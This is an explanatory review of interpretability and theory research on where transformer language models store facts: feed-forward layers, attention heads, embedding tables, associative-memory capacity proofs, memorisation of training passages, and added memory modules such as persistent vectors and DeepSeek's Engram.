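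Removing the feed-forward layers reduces how much a model knows because it removes two thirds of the weights in each layer, but the model still stores about the same number of bits per parameter. If a model with 12 million weights in its layers stores 24 million bits, the version without feed-forward layers has 4 million weights left and stores about 8 million bits. So a weight in an attention layer can hold about as much as a weight in a feed-forward layer, given enough training. A complete GPT might keep most of its facts in the feed-forward layers simply because most of its weights are there, but this experiment doesn't measure how a complete model divides its facts between the two types of layer.

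With 100 exposures, the models without feed-forward layers stored less knowledge than those with them, even though Allen-Zhu and Li tried three learning rates for each and kept the best. Since the gap closes with more training, they attribute it to slower learning. Also at 100 exposures, the gated feed-forward layers that Llama and Mistral use reduced capacity by a factor of about 1.3 compared with GPT-2's simpler ones.

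They also replaced each feed-forward layer with 32 small experts, of which the model used one or two for each token. The model then used only about one-eleventh of its weights for each token, but the number of bits of knowledge it stored per parameter, counting all experts, fell only by a factor of 1.3 when it saw each fact 1,000 times in training, and 1.5 when it saw each fact 100 times. Experts can evidently store facts even though most tokens don't use them. If so, attention could hold only a small part of what a model like gpt-oss-120b can store, because the experts have about 99% of its combined attention and feed-forward weights.

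Allen-Zhu and Li also report, without giving detailed results, that removing the last of L layers from models close to full capacity destroyed much more than 1/L of the knowledge. They conclude that facts are not stored in individual layers. But the last layer may also convert answers into a form that the unembedding can use, in which case removing it would prevent the model from outputting facts stored elsewhere.

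### Freezing a part instead of removing it

Removing the feed-forward layers changes the shape of the network. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, kept the shape and froze some of the weights at their random starting values. They froze the feed-forward layers in one version of a small Llama-style model and the query and key matrices in another. In a third version, called MixiT, they replaced the attention pattern with a fixed random one. MixiT can still mix information from different positions, but the weight it gives each position doesn't depend on what that position contains.

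The models were trained on 262,144 random key-value pairs to test storage. Each value is one of 512 numbers, so each pair counts as 9 bits of information.

| Frozen part | Pairs recalled | Trainable weights | Bits per trainable weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 790,400 | 2.98 |
| Queries and keys | 69% | 724,352 | 2.25 |
| Whole attention pattern (MixiT) | 67% | 724,736 | 2.18 |
| Feed-forward layers | 19% | 394,880 | 1.13 |

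Dong and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers do most of the memorising and that attention adds to it. The amounts in the table support this, but the last column may understate how well attention stores facts. The weight counts fit a two-layer model of width 128, with about 262,000 weights in its embedding and unembedding tables. These tables make up two thirds of the trainable weights when the feed-forward layers are frozen. Excluding them from the count gives about 3.4 bits per weight for the model with frozen feed-forward layers and 3.5 for the model with frozen queries and keys. By this measure, the feed-forward layers memorise more mainly because they are bigger, which agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's result at 1,000 exposures.

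The contribution of attention is also larger than its size would suggest. Letting the model train its queries and keys adds only 66,048 weights, but the model then stores about 730,000 more bits, or 11 for each added weight. Since no version stored nearly that much per weight overall, the learned attention patterns probably help the other weights store more. (Frozen queries and keys could also just slow training down, so that the model had not yet reached its limit.)

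The results reverse when the answer is in the prompt. In one task, the prompt contains up to 30 key-value pairs, and the model must give the value for one of the keys. The pairs are new each time, so the model can't rely on memorized answers. The model with frozen feed-forward layers answered 100% of these questions correctly, while MixiT answered only 11%. The model with frozen queries and keys still scored 97% and formed induction heads, because random matrices still produce attention scores that depend on their input, and the model can learn to adjust that input.

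On Wikipedia text, log perplexity was 2.78 for the full model, 3.07 with frozen queries and keys, and 3.73 for MixiT. Dong and colleagues report no result for frozen feed-forward layers on ordinary text, so the comparison of the two sublayers as stores of knowledge relies on the results for random pairs.

### Common word pairs and information from the prompt

Feed-forward layers seem to end up storing many associations, even if attention layers can store them too. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) suggest in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* that this happens because feed-forward layers learn them first.

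In one experiment, researchers trained a two-layer model on sequences of 256 tokens, using 65 characters and one extra token that stands in for a common word like "the". One character, say "q", is the trigger. In each sequence, a random character, say "m", is the trigger's partner. Whenever "q" occurs, the next token is "m" half the time and the common token the other half. The sequence ends with "q", and the model must predict what follows. It can learn from training that the common token often follows "q", because this is true in every sequence. But the partner changes from one sequence to the next, so the model has to find it in the prompt.

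The trained model correctly gave the common token a probability of about 50%. When Chen and colleagues removed the second feed-forward layer, the partner's probability rose to about 98%, so that layer had been supplying the common token. Attention in the second layer focused on places where "q" came before its partner and avoided those where it came before the common token. The model had learned the common token first, within a few training steps.

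To explain the order, they analysed the first training step of a simpler model with one attention layer and one linear feed-forward layer, both starting at zero. At the end of a sequence, the feed-forward layer always receives "q", and the right answer is often the common token, so many training examples push its weights in the same direction. Attention starts out spread evenly over the whole sequence. Its value matrix therefore receives an average of many tokens, in which the link between "q" and the common token is weak. With N characters in the vocabulary and a probability α for the common token, the first step raises its lead over the other tokens by roughly

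feed-forward: α

attention: α / N

if both use a learning rate of 1. For α = 0.5 and N = 65, these are 0.5 and about 0.008. Random variation between training examples easily drowns out the smaller signal. Attention needs a number of examples proportional to N to learn the pair reliably, while the number that the feed-forward layer needs hardly depends on N. Once the feed-forward layer predicts the common token, the next step trains attention to prefer the partner. The proofs cover only these first steps, but the larger model behaved as they predict.

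Chen and colleagues also studied models without feed-forward layers, in which the attention value matrix learned both the common token and the partner. Attention can therefore also store an association in this task, but learns it more slowly when it has to compete. This fits the biography results, where models without feed-forward layers did worse at 100 exposures but caught up at 1,000.

They then looked for the same division in Pythia-1B using LASER, a 2023 method that splits a weight matrix into components ordered by strength and keeps only the strongest, often fewer than a fifth. For the prompt "Madrid is located in", the full model gave "the" a probability of 50% and "Spain" 8%. With its feed-forward weights trimmed, it gave "the" 3% and "Spain" 30%. Training checkpoints show that the model learned to predict "the" after about 10 steps and "Spain" much later.

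This test shows that weaker components of some feed-forward weights promote common words. It doesn't show where the link between Madrid and Spain is stored, or that feed-forward layers don't hold facts. "Spain" isn't in the prompt, so the trimmed model must still get it from its weights, which include the strongest components of the trimmed matrices. Chen and colleagues count the answer as reasoning from context because it depends on "Madrid" and not only on the last word, "in". The full model could also produce "Spain" without trimming if the prompt ended in "in the country of".

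Trimming does not help in general either. On a set of school mathematics problems, it raised the score of Microsoft's Phi-3 from 56.0% to 66.1% when the prompt contained one worked example. With eight examples, Phi-3's score fell slightly, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 56.0% to 53.8%.

### What carries over to large models

For several reasons, small synthetic experiments can't show what share of the facts attention stores in a model trained on ordinary text.

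The invented facts in the biographies follow no pattern, so the model must store each one separately. A person's name, for example, does not make one university more likely than another. Real facts are related to each other, and the embeddings may already hold part of a link such as the one between France and Paris. In the biographies, attention is also needed for little besides connecting names with attributes. In ordinary text it has to handle grammar, repetition and references to earlier sentences, which may leave fewer of its weights for facts.

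Most facts also occur among a great deal of other text. Allen-Zhu and Li tested the effect of this by taking seven eighths of the training tokens from filler, which consisted of biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom the model never saw twice. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, capacity for those facts fell by a factor of about 20. Even with 1,000 exposures, it was 1.3 times lower than with 100 exposures and no filler. Adding a special token at the start of each useful biography reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one. So 2 bits per parameter is closer to a ceiling than to an estimate for a real model. They did not report the same test for models without feed-forward layers, but if filler slows learning, it might increase the advantage of the sublayer that learns faster, which would be the feed-forward layer.

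### A large model during training

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) followed a model as it learned real facts from ordinary text. They examined 40 checkpoints of OLMo-7B, an open model with 32 layers and 1,024 attention heads, and the finished model. Their 160 facts include capitals, company headquarters, film directors and authors. The model first reached 80% accuracy on questions about places and similar categories after about 100 billion training tokens. It took nearly 300 billion to reach the same accuracy on people's names.

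To find which components the model used, the researchers traced each prediction backward and kept only the connections that contributed more than a set threshold. They then sorted attention heads and feed-forward layers by how widely the model used them: for text in general, for subjects and answers, for the answers to one kind of question, or for a single answer.

The number of attention heads in use grew from 113 at the first checkpoint to 423 at the end of training. Heads with a general role rose from 94 to 233, and heads that served only single answers rose from 11 to 99. The single-answer heads were less stable than the general ones. From one checkpoint to the next, 48% of them kept their role and 29% dropped out of use, while 95% of general heads kept their role. All 32 feed-forward layers stayed in use throughout, mostly in a general role, though many shifted toward particular kinds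 of question at about the time accuracy passed 80%.

If a head stops contributing to an answer and the model still answers correctly, that head was probably not the only place that stored the answer. The turnover among heads therefore fits the view that they retrieve facts stored elsewhere. But the apparent stability of the feed-forward layers is weak evidence that they store the facts. Hakimi and colleagues point out that a feed-forward layer contains many neurons, so it can look general even if each neuron is specialised. They also used a threshold of 0.9 for feed-forward layers and 0.1 for heads. A fairer comparison would track individual neurons, but they lacked the computing resources to do this.

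The figure they stress most should also be interpreted carefully. They compared the single-answer heads in the finished model with those in the last checkpoint before it, dividing the number of heads in both sets by the number in at least one. The result was only 0.2, which for two sets of 100 heads would mean about 33 in common. But that checkpoint came after 838 billion tokens and the finished model after 2.7 trillion, so most of the training took place between the two.

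### Passages learned word for word

Language models can also recite passages from their training text. Researchers usually test this by giving the model a fixed number of tokens from the start of a passage, such as 32, and checking whether it continues with exactly the tokens that followed in the original. Reciting a passage requires many correct words in a particular order, while recalling a fact such as France's capital requires only one, and that fact may have appeared in thousands of different training sentences.

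Several recent studies found that recitation depends on attention. In *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) switched off attention in one layer at a time in GPT-Neo and Pythia models by making every position attend only to itself. Doing so in the last quarter of GPT-Neo 1.3B's layers greatly reduced recitation but hardly affected scores on general tests. Doing so in early layers left the model unable to write coherent text. The effect was weaker in larger models. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that pruning redundant attention heads also suppresses recitation in Pythia models and GPT-2 XL.

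Menta and colleagues conclude that late attention layers are primarily responsible for memorisation, but they did not test the feed-forward layers, so their results don't show which sublayer matters more. Exact recitation is also easy to disrupt. If an intervention lowers the chance of getting each token right from 100% to 95%, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting 32 right in a row is 0.95³², or about 19%. A sublayer that only slightly raises the probability of the correct token could therefore seem essential to recitation.

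Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, compared where Pythia models learn passages with which weights they need to recite them. They estimated how much a training step on a passage would improve the model's prediction of that passage, and through which weights. For memorised passages, the estimated improvement was largest through the feed-forward layers and the lower part of the network. They then set the most influential weights, excluding the embeddings, to zero. In Pythia-1B, zeroing about 0.002% of the weights stopped nearly all recitation, and most of these weights were in attention layers.

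In the same model, zeroing one head in the first layer left only 6 of 64 memorised passages intact. It also raised the loss on other text by about 0.25, which lowers the probability of the right token by about 22% on average, so the head does more than help with recitation. One head is unlikely to hold nearly all these passages, so it probably supplies something the model needs to recite any of them, such as information about the preceding tokens, while the words themselves come from many weights. Eichin and colleagues found no such head in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more, though they searched only the three attention layers that seemed most relevant.

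*Guess or Recall?* (2025) describes two earlier studies, both from 2024, that support the same conclusion. Stoehr and colleagues linked recitation to one attention head in the lower layers of a model. Huang and colleagues found that certain tokens in the prompt trigger parts of a passage, while the model's general language ability fills in the rest. If this is right, no single place in the network stores a whole paragraph.

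It is less clear whether facts survive when recitation fails. Of the general tests Menta and colleagues used, ARC, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, comes closest to testing facts. Switching off late attention in GPT-Neo 1.3B hardly changed its score on the easier questions. But the model only had to rank the right answer above a few others, which is much easier than producing it.

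## Evidence from theory: how many facts each kind of layer can hold

A training experiment measures what one model stored, but the model might have stored more with a longer run or a different learning rate. Theorists avoid this problem by choosing the weights themselves and proving how many facts a layer of a given size can hold. Most of them treat a weight matrix as an associative memory, the same sum of outer products that Wang and Sato used to describe induction heads and that ROME uses to edit facts. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) traces the idea to models that Amari, Anderson, Nakano and Kohonen published in 1972.

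### A memory built by hand

Take three keys in two dimensions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), all of length one, and let each key's value be the key itself. The outer product of a key with its value is a 2 × 2 matrix, and the memory is the sum of the three:

W = [[1, 0], [0, 0]] + [[0, 0], [0, 1]] + [[0.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]] = [[1.36, 0.48], [0.48, 1.64]]

Multiplying a key by W and taking the dot product of the result with each stored value gives every value a score, much as the unembedding scores words. The value with the highest score is the one recalled.

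| Key | Output | Score of (1, 0) | Score of (0, 1) | Score of (0.6, 0.8) | Lead of the right answer | Lead if the output were exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1.36, 0.48) | 1.36 | 0.48 | 1.20 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| (0, 1) | (0.48, 1.64) | 0.48 | 1.64 | 1.60 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (1.20, 1.60) | 1.20 | 1.60 | 2.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

All three keys score highest with their own values, although the memory has only two dimensions. The outputs are not exact, however. The key (0, 1) has a dot product of 0.8 with the third key, so its output also contains 0.8 times the third value. This interference cuts the lead of the right answer from 0.20 to 0.04. (For the third key, the interference happens to point toward the right answer and increases its lead.)

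Adding a fourth pair, (0.8, 0.6) mapped to itself, makes this memory return wrong values. The output for (1, 0) becomes (2, 0.96), which scores 2.00 with the right value and 2.18 with the new one. The key (0, 1) fails in the same way. The identity matrix would return all four values perfectly, but only because each value equals its key. That shortcut doesn't exist when the values are unrelated to the keys.

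### More pairs than dimensions

In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved how many pairs fit in a larger matrix. They assumed that every input and output token has a fixed, random embedding of length one.

In d dimensions, two such vectors have a dot product of about 1/√d, positive or negative. When the memory recalls one of N pairs, nearly all the other pairs add a small term to a wrong answer's score. Each term is the dot product of two keys times the dot product of two values, so it is about 1/d in size. Because the signs are random, N of these terms add up to only about √N/d, while the right answer scores about 1. The interference therefore stays small as long as N is well below d², the number of weights in the matrix.

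With d = 1,000 and N = 10,000, the interference is typically about 0.1. It is several times larger in the worst of the 100 million input-output combinations, so a memory that must never fail needs spare capacity. Nichani and colleagues prove that the summed matrix recalls every pair, with high probability, if d² exceeds N by a factor that depends only on log N. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* gives this factor as (log N)⁴, which is several thousand for 10,000 pairs. The memories that Nichani and colleagues trained did much better, since d² only had to grow in proportion to N log N.

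The result depends on the embeddings overlapping, since at most d keys can be exactly perpendicular. The result also requires every input to have its own output. If thousands of people were born in London, each adds the overlap between two keys, about 1/√d, to London's score whenever the matrix is used to look up someone else's birthplace. These terms are much larger than 1/d, and in the worst case the matrix holds only about d pairs.

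A feed-forward layer with m neurons can hold N pairs if m × d exceeds N by a similar factor. In this construction, the input weights are random, and the output weights combine the neurons so that each stored pair counts in proportion to a power of the dot product between its key and the input. This suppresses weak matches. In the hand-built memory with four pairs, cubing the dot products turns 0.8 into 0.51 and 0.6 into 0.22. The key (1, 0) now scores 1.54 with its own value and 1.52 with the closest rival, and all four keys give the right answer again.

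Storing N independent pairs with M possible outputs takes N log₂ M bits, wherever the model stores them. Both constructions come within logarithmic factors of this limit, so no method can do much better. In theory, then, neither an attention matrix nor a feed-forward layer can store far more facts per weight than the other. A feed-forward layer is easier to enlarge, though, because m can increase without a wider residual stream.

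### One layer that recalls every fact

Nichani and colleagues then built one-layer Transformers out of such memories. Their task has S subjects and R relations. Each prompt contains one subject and one relation at random positions among meaningless tokens, and the model must give the answer for that pair. Each relation, such as capital or currency, has at most D possible answers, and no two relations share an answer.

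They prove that one layer can answer every prompt correctly if it has enough attention weights or enough feed-forward weights. In both constructions, the query-key matrices make the heads attend only to the subject and the relation.

If attention stores the facts, the value-output matrices map "France" and "capital" each to the sum of all the answers that go with that token. Only "Paris" gets support from both tokens. Chughtai and colleagues found subject heads and relation heads in Pythia that work in much the same way.

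If the feed-forward layer stores the facts, the attention heads only copy the vectors for "France" and "capital" to the last position, and the feed-forward layer maps the sum of those vectors to "Paris".

Ignoring constants and logarithms, both versions need a total head width (the number of heads times the width of each) of at least S + R. For storage in attention, the stream must also be at least as wide as the larger of R and D. For storage in the feed-forward layer, m × d must be at least S × R, the number of facts, and there must be at least as many neurons as facts that share an answer.

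These conditions are less favorable to attention than the summary "either is enough" suggests. With 200 countries and 10 relations, each with 200 possible answers, there are 2,000 facts. The feed-forward version then needs m × d of about 2,000, while the attention version needs a total head width of about 210 and a stream width of about 200, for a product of about 42,000. The attention version's size is proportional to the number of facts only if there are at least as many relations as possible answers to each, which is unusual for real facts. A smaller construction may exist, because the theorem shows only that this size is sufficient.

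To test the trade-off, Nichani and colleagues trained one-layer models on 1,024 facts (32 subjects and 32 relations, with 8 possible answers per relation) and varied the number of attention and feed-forward weights. Accuracy stayed near 100% as they exchanged feed-forward weights for attention weights, as long as attention kept enough weights to find the subject and the relation. Across models of many shapes, the number of facts a model could store grew in proportion to its total number of weights. A model can evidently keep some of its facts in each sublayer. But these data have four times as many relations as possible answers per relation, so the exchange may be less even for facts such as capitals, which have many possible answers.

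### Feed-forward layers built to hold facts

The simplest way to store facts in a feed-forward layer is to give each fact its own neurons. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) does this with perpendicular embeddings and three neurons for every possible pair of a subject and an answer. The layer can then retrieve any one of the subject, relation and answer from the other two. But 200 countries and 200 capitals would require 120,000 neurons, so an efficient layer has to share neurons among many facts.

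Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, built a feed-forward layer that stores facts using short codes. The first part of the layer turns each key into a code whose length grows with log F, where F is the number of facts. The output matrix then expands the code into a vector that scores highest with the right answer. The codes can be short because a random projection into relatively few dimensions roughly preserves dot products. If the output embeddings are well separated, the layer needs about F log F weights, the best possible rate of growth. It needs more if the embeddings are close together.

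To store the same number of facts, this constructed layer needed 5 to 150 times fewer weights than the one by Nichani and colleagues. A layer trained by gradient descent needed about 20 times fewer than the constructed layer. The construction explains how the size of a trained layer grows with the number of facts, but not how trained layers store those facts in so few weights.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, achieved the same growth with a layer that works as an associative memory in which pairs count by the square of their dot product. They prove that, for random embeddings, the right answer leads every other by at least

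1 − C √(F log F / (m d))

where C is a constant. The 1 is the signal and the second term is the interference from the other facts.

If the key is exact, the right value only has to score higher than the others, but a head that attends partly to irrelevant tokens produces an inexact key. In the memory of three pairs, the right value for the key (0, 1) leads by only 0.04. Suppose attention produces (0.1, 0.995) instead, which is less than six degrees off. The third value then scores 1.71 and the right value 1.68, so the memory returns the wrong value for a pair it has stored.

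Garcia and colleagues saw this in a one-layer Transformer. The feed-forward layer they inserted stored all the facts as soon as the smallest lead was positive, but the whole model became accurate only when that lead was well above zero. The error in the keys grew with the number of irrelevant tokens in the prompt. Dugan and colleagues found a related trade-off. Layers that held more facts were harder for a Transformer to use, apparently because their output was too sensitive to small changes in the input.

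To make their layers usable, Dugan and colleagues had to change the Transformer. They gave it the same embeddings as the inserted layer, removed the residual connections, froze the normalisation before the feed-forward layer, and fixed W_V and W_O so that attention passed vectors on unchanged. They then tested where the facts were stored by swapping in a feed-forward layer that held different facts. The model gave the new answers more than 99% of the time without further training.

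Garcia and colleagues used such a swap to edit a small model of sentences about books and their authors. After they changed 10% of the facts, the model scored 0.999 on a combined measure of whether edits succeed, carry over to paraphrases and leave other facts unchanged. The best method that adjusts existing weights scored 0.550.

A Transformer can store all its facts in its feed-forward layer if researchers set it up that way. But they inserted a feed-forward layer that already held the facts, and Dugan and colleagues also fixed the attention matrices that could have held some of them. The swaps therefore don't show how an ordinary model would divide its facts between attention and feed-forward layers.

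### Facts in the embeddings

All these proofs also assume that the embeddings are fixed. Nichani and colleagues justify this by arguing that a memory is one small part of a large network, so the embeddings can't be tailored to it. But the embeddings in GPT models are trained, so the embedding table is a third place where a model could store facts.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) shows that the other weights have little to do when the embeddings store the facts. Suppose every answer belongs to only one subject and one relation. Each subject and each relation gets a code, and the answer's embedding consists of the two codes side by side. The embedding of "Paris" is then the code for "France" followed by the code for "capital". When attention adds the vectors for "France" and "capital", the sum is the vector for "Paris". The model therefore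 needs no feed-forward layer, and its attention weights contain no information about France.

The trick fails when relations share answers, since London can be one person's birthplace and another's workplace. The main theorem covers this case for N subjects and R relations, where each relation randomly pairs the subjects one to one with the same N answers. It shows that one layer can recall all N × R facts with a stream of width 6R log₂ N + 1 and a feed-forward layer whose width also grows only with R log N.

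The subject's embedding is a stack of R blocks, and each block contains the code of one answer, made of entries 1 and −1. In a reduced version with two relations, a person's embedding might be

(1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0)

where (1, −1) is the code of her birthplace and (−1, 1) that of her workplace. The vector for "birthplace" is zero except for the number 1 in the last entry, and the one for "workplace" has a 2 there. Attention adds the subject and the relation, which gives (1, −1 | −1, 1 | 1). For each block v, the feed-forward layer then computes

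max(0, v − f) − max(0, −v − f)

where f is twice the difference between the relation's number and the block's. For the first block f is 0, and the formula returns v unchanged. For the second block f is 2, which makes every entry negative before the cut-off, so the block disappears. Adding the blocks leaves (1, −1), the birthplace.

The feed-forward layer selects an answer without containing any facts about the person. Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that attention can select the answer instead, with one head per relation and no feed-forward layer. Either way, the facts are in the embedding table. The model doesn't save space overall, because each fact takes up 6 log₂ N numbers in the table, where N is the number of subjects (72 numbers for 4,096 subjects). But the model looks up only one row of the table for each token, which takes less computation than multiplying by a large matrix.

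Questions that take several steps, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?", have too many possible answers for an embedding to store. With 16 relations, three steps can lead to 4,096 different answers. To answer in a single pass, the model needs either embeddings large enough to hold all of them or a much larger feed-forward layer that holds the facts and works through the steps. If the model writes down each intermediate answer, it can look up that answer's embedding and needs hardly more room than for a one-step question.

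### The same feed-forward layer with new facts

Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer models on 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations to see whether gradient descent finds a similar solution. For comparison, they froze the subjects' embeddings at random values in some models.

| | Trained embeddings | Frozen random embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest tested width that held all 65,536 facts | 128 | 512 |
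| Growth of the necessary width with the number of subjects | logarithmic | a power of the number |
| Share of answers that a linear map could read from the subject's embedding | nearly all | chance level |
| In models that were too small, share of errors that named another answer for the same subject | 84% | 39% |

(The last row compares models with about 55–60% accuracy.)

The sizes alone suggest that the facts are mostly in the embeddings. At width 128, the feed-forward layer has 131,072 weights, or two per fact. At the roughly two bits per weight that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, the layer could hold about four bits per fact, a third of the approximately 12 bits that each fact contains.

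Ravfogel and colleagues then tested the feed-forward layer. They froze the trained model and again matched subjects with answers at random, so that every fact was new. They used the linear maps that read answers out of the old embeddings to calculate embeddings that would encode the new answers, and put these into the model. The frozen layer gave many correct answers to the new questions without retraining. In the models with random embeddings, the same procedure produced accuracy near chance, as expected if the other weights held the facts.

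Dugan and colleagues changed a model's facts by replacing its feed-forward layer, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues changed them by replacing the embeddings and keeping the layer. The embedding test is better evidence about what training does, because Ravfogel and colleagues let training decide where the facts went. However, the random facts differ from most real ones because all relations share the same possible answers. A capital is never a currency, for example, so a model trained on real facts can rule out most wrong answers from the relation alone.

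### Signs of this in pretrained models

In a large model, most subjects have no embedding of their own. "Angela Merkel" is at least two tokens, so the model has to build a vector for her in its early layers. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore looked for stacked answers at every layer of five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each relation, they trained a linear map from the subject's vector to the unembedding column of the answer's first token and tested it on other subjects.

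For facts about people, the mean reciprocal rank of the answer averaged 0.44 at the embeddings and 0.69 at the best layer. In the same test on facts from Wikipedia that three of the models knew, the map's first guess was right in 53–55% of cases, compared with 14–18% for always guessing the most common answer. Accuracy was highest about three quarters of the way up the network and varied by relation, from about 85% for the languages a person speaks to 30–40% for places of birth.

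Some of this needs no stored fact about the individual, since a name often reveals a person's language or country. The rise through the layers is consistent with the enrichment that Geva and colleagues (2023) traced mainly to feed-forward layers. If those layers write the stack of answers, their weights still hold the facts, and only the later layers would work as the theorem describes. The probe results are also correlational, because nobody replaced the stacked answers in these models to see whether the predictions changed.

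A one-layer Transformer gives clearer evidence. Ravfogel and colleagues trained it on about 184,000 sentences stating real facts about people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. Linear maps recovered the right answer from the embeddings 71% of the time, but from the layer's output only 52% of the time. Because there was no earlier layer to build the subject's vector, much of the information had to be in the embedding table.

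### From what fits to what training stores

The theorems establish that suitable weights exist. They leave open whether gradient descent finds those weights, and which of several possible solutions it prefers.

In *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026) analysed the first few training steps of a one-layer model that must find one informative token in a text and recall its label. For short texts, the model comes close to the theoretical capacity and needs barely more examples than it takes to see every token once. Longer texts require a wider model or more data. In one regime, N × d × √m must quadruple when the text length doubles, where N is now the number of training examples. Models they trained for longer followed a similar pattern, so a model trained on long documents may well store less than its weights could hold.

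Nichani and colleagues prove that when there are many more subjects than relations, a simplified attention model goes through a stage in which it uses only the relation, before it learns to use the subject. During this stage, given a prompt for the capital of France, it outputs the capital of a random country.

A model may also store facts in its embeddings even when it has room for them elsewhere. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained models to memorise which points in a network are neighbours. On small networks of points, a model with frozen embeddings and one trainable layer in the middle learned all the pairs, so that layer had enough capacity to store them. When they also trained the embeddings, points on the same path ended up with similar vectors, even if they had never occurred together in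 training.

The usual explanations don't account for the arrangement of embeddings. In wide models trained on the small networks, a lookup table of pairs formed in two training steps, while the arrangement took about a hundred, so speed of learning doesn't explain it. The arrangement also appeared when no training example required more than one step along a path. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trace it to a known tendency of much simpler embedding models, but they have no full explanation for Transformers.

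These results limit what we can conclude from Chen and colleagues' finding that feed-forward layers learn common word pairs before attention does. Their two-layer model kept its embedding and unembedding tables fixed at random values, so the experiment could compare the two sublayers, but the model could not store the pairs in its embeddings instead.

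## Evidence from architectures with a separate memory

In the models that Ravfogel and colleagues trained, the embedding table held most of the facts and the feed-forward layer only selected among them. Other researchers have added tables to much larger language models or turned the feed-forward layers into tables. If a Transformer looks up knowledge separately from its other processing, a different module should be able to do the lookup, and the effect on the model's abilities should help researchers understand what the lookup involves.

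### Trained vectors inside attention

Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, removed the feed-forward layers and gave every attention head a set of trained key-value pairs, which they call persistent vectors. The head scores these pairs together with the positions in the text, and one softmax covers both. Its output at position i, before the output matrix, is

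Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ + Σₙ bᵢₙ mₙ

where the vⱼ are values computed from the text, the mₙ are trained values that stay the same for every text, and all the weights a and b together add up to one.

The largest model has 36 layers of width 512 and 2,048 persistent pairs per head. Its persistent vectors contain about 76 million weights and its attention matrices about 38 million, the same two-to-one proportion as in a standard GPT layer. On enwik8, a Wikipedia extract that models predict one character at a time, it scored 0.98 bits per character, the same as a Transformer with feed-forward layers and 209 million weights. On text8, a similar test, it scored 1.08 and the Transformer scored 1.07. The model did poorly without persistent vectors, but removing them also removes two thirds of its weights.

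A Transformer doesn't need separate feed-forward sublayers, but it still seems to need something like them, because the persistent vectors that replaced them are also fixed weights that return stored content. Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested two versions that separated the text from the persistent vectors more strictly, and both did worse. In the first, half the heads attended only to the text and the other half only to persistent vectors, but this version also had fewer usable weights. The second was a fairer test because it kept the number of weights and replaced the single softmax with one for the text and another for the persistent vectors. All these scores are averages over every character, so they don't show how many facts each version had learned.

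### How Engram looks things up

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from the Chinese company DeepSeek, keeps the attention and feed-forward sublayers and adds a third module called Engram.

At each position, Engram looks up the last two tokens and the last three. It merges tokens that differ only in details such as capitalization, which shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%. That still leaves nearly 10 billion possible pairs, too many to give each its own row in a table. Engram therefore uses hash functions, fixed formulas that turn any sequence of tokens into a row number. Two phrases can get the same row number, so Engram uses eight hash functions for pairs and eight for triples, each with its own table. Two phrases will rarely share a row in all eight tables. Engram joins the rows it fetches into one vector, e.

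The rows depend only on the tokens, so Engram compares them with the residual stream h before using them. Leaving out a short convolution that made little difference, the calculation is

k = eW_K and v = eW_V

g = σ(Norm(h) · Norm(k) / √d)

next h = h + g v

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A gate g of 0.9 adds most of v to the stream, and a gate of 0.05 adds almost none of it. Attention and the feed-forward layer then work on the new h as usual. In the main experiments, Engram sits at layers 2 and 15 of a 30-layer model.

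In "The capital of France is", the rows for "capital of France" could hold Paris, which Engram would add at "France". But the model predicts the answer at "is", where the last three tokens are "of France is" and leave out the relation. In "Beats Music is owned by", the last three tokens leave out the company. Attention still has to bring the fact, or the information needed to find it, to the position where the model makes the prediction.

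### Experts or a table

In a mixture-of-experts model, many weights are not used for any given token. Cheng and colleagues moved some of these from the experts to Engram's tables, keeping the total number of weights and the number used per token fixed. The loss was lowest with 20–25% of the unused weights in the tables. In a model of about 10 billion weights, the loss was 1.7109, compared with 1.7248 with experts only, which makes the right token about 1.4% more probable on average. With 60% in the tables, the models did about as well as with experts only, and beyond that they did worse.

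They then trained larger models on the same 262 billion tokens. All three in the table below use 3.8 billion weights per token. The smaller Engram model has 55 experts per layer instead of 72, and 5.7 billion weights in its tables.

| Benchmark | Experts only, 26.7 billion weights | Engram, 26.7 billion | Engram, 39.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts about mostly obscure subjects) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
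| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 55.7 | 59.0 | 60.7 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |

(The paper's abstract gives the gain on MMLU as 3.4 points, but its results show 3.0.)

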